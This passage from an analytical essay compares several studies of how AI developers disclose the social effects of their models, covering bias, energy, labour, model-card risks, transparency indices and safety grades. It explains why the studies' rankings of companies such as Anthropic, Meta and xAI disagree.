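Scores based on release documents miss anything a developer publishes later. The sample's only model from early 2019, presumably GPT-2, scored zero for bias, although OpenAI published bias tests of GPT-2 later that year. Reuel and colleagues looked at such follow-ups separately and found few, though these were usually more detailed than the release documents. Fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model did, too late for its first customers.

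### Why developers report so little

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models. One at a for-profit company said that evaluations are often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Speaking about energy, another said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".

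Interviewees also gave practical reasons, complaining that good tests don't exist for most of these subjects and take a long time to design. One said that emissions depend on where a data centre is, and that some providers of computing power won't even disclose its postal code. This explains some missing energy figures but not the decline, because developers published such figures in 2022.

The interviews are weak evidence about any particular company. Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies, and the researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional contacts and referrals. The candid answers are still useful because no company would put them in a system card.

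Some of the researchers had a stake in the results because they had helped build models or run evaluations that the study scored. Several work at Hugging Face, for instance, but its models averaged 0.43, below the industry average of 0.56, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

The choice of subjects is a bigger limitation. Reuel and colleagues included only effects that a developer can test before anyone uses the model, and excluded wider ones such as inequality and loss of trust. "Labour" in their list means the people who prepare data, so the study doesn't cover a translator who loses clients to a chatbot. A developer could score 3 on all seven subjects without examining how its products affect employment.

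### What goes wrong in practice

Developers might defend their silence on wider effects by arguing that technical faults and bias are what actually hurt people, and *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, provides some support for this argument. The researchers downloaded 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks or limitations, and most of those sections still contained the blank template. The researchers removed copies, used GPT-4o to extract the risks from the remaining cards, and merged duplicates by hand, which left 2,863 distinct risks. Some were as vague as "makes mistakes", while others gave an exact limit, such as trouble with "texts longer than 128 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

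They then compared what developers mentioned with the MIT Risk Repository and the AI Incident Database. The repository lists 967 risks from 43 sets of categories, mostly by researchers. The database had 869 incidents at the time, drawn from news reports.

Faults in the system itself made up 37% of the risks that developers mentioned, and discrimination and toxic content another 44%. The same two categories accounted for 24% and 27% of recorded incidents. So about half of the incidents were of a kind that developers do warn about. The other categories matched less well:

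| Kind of risk | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

By these figures, researchers worry about economic and environmental harm more than four times as often as it appears in incidents. A developer could conclude that the researchers have the wrong priorities.

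Rao and colleagues reject that conclusion, arguing that such harms take longer to appear, are harder to trace and are less likely to make the news. This is a strong reply, because the database contains only what somebody reported as an event. If 10,000 translators each lose a tenth of their clients over three years, there is no single event to report, so an incident database would miss the loss, however large it was.

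The evidence in the developers' favor has other weaknesses. The categories are so broad that system failures include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, which a warning about long texts would not have prevented. The developers' percentages also include copied text, because the researchers counted a risk again each time someone reused a card.

Most of these cards have little in common with a 200-page system card from Anthropic. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and many people adapt an existing model and copy its card. The low figure for malicious use in particular probably doesn't apply to frontier developers, who write at length about weapons and cyberattacks. Two of the five researchers, Šćepanović and Quercia, work at Nokia Bell Labs, a corporate laboratory.

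### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies disclose about their main model, from the raw data to its effects. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

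Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and how that use affects the economy. They disclosed more about tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often not enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

The drop from 58 to 41 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. In 2025 Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added companies they had not scored before. They also collected information differently. In 2024 every company they scored had submitted its own report, and many disclosed new facts in it. In 2025 six companies didn't submit one, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. All three companies in the bottom group were among those six. One of them, Mistral, lost 37 points in a year, and some of that drop may be because it didn't submit a report.

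Still, Meta lost 29 points even though it submitted a report. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, a change that new indicators can't explain.

Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that they finished the scores before he started and that a colleague reviewed his work. Google's score fell by six points.

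### Partnership on AI's progress report

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what providers publish once their models are in use, so it comes closer than the other studies to measuring whether developers keep their promises. It assesses 13 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, the assessment drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, and divided four practices into 19 activities.

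They rated progress in words, separately for the leaders in each practice and for everyone else:

| Practice | Leaders | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about usage | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Support and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

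(For the rest of the field's usage information, the summary page has "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.)

Usage received the top rating. Anthropic's Economic Index and OpenAI's study of ChatGPT both cover it. Partnership on AI concluded that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and its possible effects on the labour market, but not about how common harms and serious incidents are. It also found that providers warn about risks to entry-level workers but publish no research on abuse of workers or on how they source labour, including the people who label their data.

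These ratings are harder to check than the numerical scores in the other studies. The summary gives no number for "moderate", and a rating for "leaders" doesn't show what any one company did. The AI industry also contributed to the method. Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, the earlier report that set out the four practices, drew on more than 30 advisers from universities, campaign groups and industry. Their advice may have made the practices more realistic, but companies have an interest in practices that are easy to adopt.

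### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) has the most critical tone. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

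Effects on society make up a small part of these grades. One of the six areas, "current harms", is based largely on benchmarks and also covers privacy, watermarks, military use and the handling of major incidents. No indicator covers employment, bias research or energy. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its approach "likely understates the true scope of harm", and lists self-harm, education and environmental harm among the effects that are hard to compare.

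Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own views. A company scores higher if it answers the institute's survey, or endorses a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company might reasonably oppose such a ban and still be careful with its products. But these are only two of the 37 indicators, and they can't explain the difference between a C+ and an F.

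### Why the rankings disagree

A company's position depends heavily on which study one reads:

| Developer | Detail on social effects, 0–3 (Reuel and colleagues) | Transparency in 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Safety in 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | Middle group | C |
| Meta | 1.18 | Middle group | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | Middle group | F |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | Middle group | C |
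| Anthropic | 0.51 | Middle group | C+ |
| Mistral | 0.32 | Bottom group | F |
| xAI | 0.00 | Bottom group | F |

Anthropic has the best grade for safety but comes fifth of these seven for detail on social effects. The institute's experts give a lot of weight to Anthropic's long sections on weapons and sabotage, but Reuel and colleagues deliberately excluded such dangers. Anthropic also scored zero for energy on all nine of its models in their sample. DeepSeek failed on safety but scored slightly higher than OpenAI on social effects, partly because of what it disclosed about its costs.

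Meta's second place has more to do with the years each study covered. Reuel and colleagues averaged each company's models over several years, so Meta still benefits from its detailed energy figures for older models. Wan and colleagues assessed only each company's current flagship model. Of the six companies in all three editions of their index, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025.

IBM scored highest on transparency but averaged less than 1 out of 3 for detail on social effects. Many of the transparency indicators concern data and computing power, which a company can disclose fully without testing for bias. OpenAI scored highest when Wang and colleagues rated companies on the White House pledges, because those pledges mostly concern security, testing and safety teams.

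The studies also seem to disagree about the trend, though both findings can be right. Partnership on AI reports progress on usage information, while Wan and colleagues describe usage and economic impact as among the subjects companies disclose least. A few companies published large studies of usage in 2025 and early 2026, which is enough for a good rating for leaders but would barely change an average over 13 companies. Partnership on AI also finished later, publishing its report on 29 April 2026.

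The studies agree most clearly about xAI and Mistral, which do badly wherever they appear in the table. Some of the agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people worked on more than one. Klyman is an author of both the transparency index and the study by Reuel and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that transparency fell in 2025 after rising the year before, but Wan and colleagues, several of them at Stanford, had already reported both changes. The Future of Life Institute's seven graders had no part in the transparency index or the study by Reuel and colleagues, so their failing grades for xAI and Mistral are better confirmation, even though two of the benchmarks they saw came from Stanford.
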